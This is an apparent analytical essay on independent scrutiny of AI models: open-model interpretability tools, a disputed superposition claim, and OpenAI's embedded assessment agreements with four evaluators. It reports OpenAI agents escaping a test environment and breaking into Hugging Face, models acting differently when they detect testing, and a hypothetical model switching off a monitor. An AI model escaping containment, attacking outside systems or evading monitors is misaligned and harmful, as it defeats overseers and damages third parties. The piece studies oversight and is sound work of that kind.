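Anyone can publish what they find in an open-weight model without the developer's approval, and the tools for studying these models have improved. Neuronpedia, a free website, lets anyone look up a feature from Gemma Scope, read the texts that activate it most, and use it to steer a model without writing code. A reader who doubts a feature's published label can type in a counterexample and see whether the feature activates.

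For larger models, the main public service is the National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau's group at Northeastern runs with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. It keeps big open-weight models running on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which activations to read or change, and the service runs it inside the model and returns the results. A student can therefore copy activations between runs of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters without owning the processors.

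Services like this partly respond to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), in which Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that university-only teams had become less common in research that needs the most computing power, especially research on the large models that others build on. Academics were turning instead to models that industry had already trained. Besiroglu and colleagues feared that influential models would get less scrutiny, and recommended public computing infrastructure that would give priority to interpretability, safety and security. Later that year Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources three out of five or lower.

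In 2024 the problem for academics was largely that the best models were closed. By the summer of 2026 anyone could download Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, each trillion takes up about a terabyte of memory, so holding a third or less of the model requires thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes each. Academics have more to study than they did, but they again need somebody else's machines to study the largest open models.

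Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to give away. Google DeepMind released a second Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025, nine months after its own researchers had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The release is generous and useful, but it makes it easiest for students to study Google's models with a method that Google DeepMind's researchers no longer consider the most promising. This influences what students work on, though they can still publish whatever they find.

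### A bold claim about an open model

A claim Nick Cammarata made in October 2026 shows how far open models help. Cammarata, who worked on the Circuits project at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, argued in a company blog post that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for superposition. This theory, which he helped propose, holds that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it detects a V shape, which cats and cars both contain.

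He thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings acquired them through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which one meaning leads to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reported similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

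Reactions to the post were divided. The newsletter thezvi, which collected many of them, quotes Dean W. Ball of OpenAI, who thought it might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. Evžen Wybitul observed that half of the people he followed were OpenAI staff outside interpretability who were ecstatic, and the other half were interpretability researchers who thought the work was fine. According to the newsletter, the work is solid but partly overstated, and the figures behind the jump some readers saw, from 1.7 to 90 per cent of neurons being interpretable, are not comparable.

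It isn't clear whether the claim helps or hurts Goodfire commercially. A company that sells tools for understanding models gains if customers believe that models can be understood. But Goodfire has also sold products built on sparse autoencoders, whose main justification was that neurons are hard to read directly, so the claim undercuts some of its own earlier work. Cammarata's admission that he was wrong about superposition also counts in his favour. The praise for the post from people at OpenAI deserves a little more suspicion because the company had recently discussed buying Goodfire, though they may not have cared about that.

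The more serious worry is about the method, because a clever person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples. Cammarata says he often gets unstuck by asking how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns, and that a neuron that seems to have no single meaning may only be one that nobody has explained yet. This is a useful way to look for explanations, and the usual protection against false ones is to test their predictions. If the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to an open book seen from the end but not to a cat curled up in a ball. In an independent audit, one group would write the explanations, and a second group, who had not seen the examples that activate the neuron most, would use those explanations to predict when it fires.

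None of the reactions above is a replication of this kind. The choice of an open model matters because anyone with a few processors could attempt one on Qwen3-32B. Checking the claim about Kimi K3 would take far more hardware. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms, because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 2 to 4 per cent of its poles is about 65,000 to 130,000. A safety researcher looking for one concealed plan would want to know what those do and how the readable neurons work together.

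### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Researchers can't use open models to settle questions about a model that only its developer can examine. This problem became urgent in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated afterwards, and got six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

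Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally long before release, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI, matching a pledge from Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

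| Assessor | Task | Limits of the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
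| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining model internals | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's reasons for the programme. OpenAI says that public reports from independent assessors would show people how labs manage risks, and that outsiders might find failures the company had not anticipated. It says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that technology companies signed in September. OpenAI adds that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no agreed standards for embedded assessments yet.

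Depending on the assessment, OpenAI provides Apollo Research with model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with staff. It can refuse requests that are technically infeasible or that raise security or intellectual property concerns. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, OpenAI has promised not to refuse merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, because Apollo can't tell whether OpenAI had an honest reason for withholding a document without knowing what is in it.

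Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo finds that a model tried to switch off a monitor, and the evidence is a log that reveals how the monitor works. Apollo could publish the conclusion without the log and explain how the missing evidence weakens the case, but readers would have to trust Apollo about what the log showed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement, though Apollo had wanted more. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo thinks evaluators should be able to share their findings with a suitable outside audience even if the developer objects.

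The rules on interviews are the tightest. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else raises confidential matters related to the research, Apollo has to end the conversation and go through the company. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that her team had ignored an alert, and OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined a confirmation and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

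OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information in a collaboration with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, a cautious employee would now hesitate to talk to an assessor. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, he describes Altman's September promise as "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly. In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

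Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the METR project was extremely narrow, but that the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which one would expect to be an embedded evaluator's main job.

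These objections are right that the agreements don't fulfil the September promise. But researchers and companies already normally negotiated what could be disclosed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies also approved which non-public information METR could publish. The most useful advance in Apollo's terms is that Apollo can report a company's refusal to allow publication, because suppressing failed tests does the most damage when nobody knows that the tests took place.

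Of the four independent assessments of OpenAI, Goodfire's depends most on interpretability and least resembles an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will also publish findings along the way. thezvi thought it looked much like contract work. There is nothing wrong with that, and it may well help OpenAI train safer models. But people who hear that the assessors are independent may count Goodfire's work as outside scrutiny, when it is closer to that of a good consultant.

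The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In financial auditing, a cooling-off period restricts moves between an auditor and the company it audits. American law, for instance, generally prevents a firm from auditing a listed company for a year after someone on the audit team takes a top finance job there. AI safety needs such rules more than most fields because assessors and lab staff come from the same fellowships and apply for the same jobs, and an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to soften criticism of it.

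Apollo Research published its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that evaluation. But it generally charges the companies it works for market rates. Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but accountants have a legal duty to the public and a regulator that can punish them. AI evaluators are mostly held to account by their reputations, and their clients can decide not to hire them again.

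### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but papers usually omit the facts that matter most here. They list grants, but seldom salaries, donated computing or special access to a model. To judge whether findings might be distorted, readers most need to know whether a company had the right to review, delay or block the paper, which authors could state in one sentence. Researchers could also register their planned tests publicly before running them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If a team registers ten tests of a deception probe and reports six, readers can ask about the other four. Companies would object, correctly for some projects, that the plans reveal their research to rivals.

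Pooling money from several companies is supposed to stop any one of them from punishing a researcher. The AI Safety Fund pools money this way and has an independent body administer the grants. But pooling isn't enough, because the Council for Tobacco Research was also a pooled fund, and the industry's lawyers still chose projects for it. A fund for interpretability would also need to bar donors from influencing topics or seeing results before publication. Donors with Anthropic shares could contribute on the same terms.

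A government can pay for evaluations without having an AI product to sell. UK AISI argues that outside evaluations often get their legitimacy from being independent and free of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to examine. It also thinks the science is too young for an evaluation to certify that a model is safe. Public money means the institute doesn't need funding from companies, but it still relies largely on their cooperation to see unreleased models.

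Public infrastructure helps researchers with any question they can answer by studying open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric's $9 million in funding is small by the industry's standards, and a larger facility could keep models the size of Kimi K3 available to anyone with a good proposal. It would not help researchers study closed models, and it would lose much of its value if developers stopped releasing strong open ones.

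Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to look inside a model because it may behave differently when it detects a test. Such access gives interpretability a public role that it doesn't have when a company uses it privately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the developer's decisions.

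Developers reasonably object that each additional person with access to a model's parameters gives thieves another way to get them. But evaluators don't need a copy of the model. The Northeastern service already lets people experiment on a model without downloading it, and a developer could offer approved evaluators the same access on its own machines. The developer would then see every experiment and could guess the findings before publication, so the rules would have to bar it from using that knowledge to interfere.

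All these arrangements are weaker while they remain voluntary. OpenAI agreed the scope of each assessment with the assessor, and it can decline to renew any of the arrangements. An evaluator with a legal right to inspect a model would not have to stay on good terms with the developer to inspect it again.
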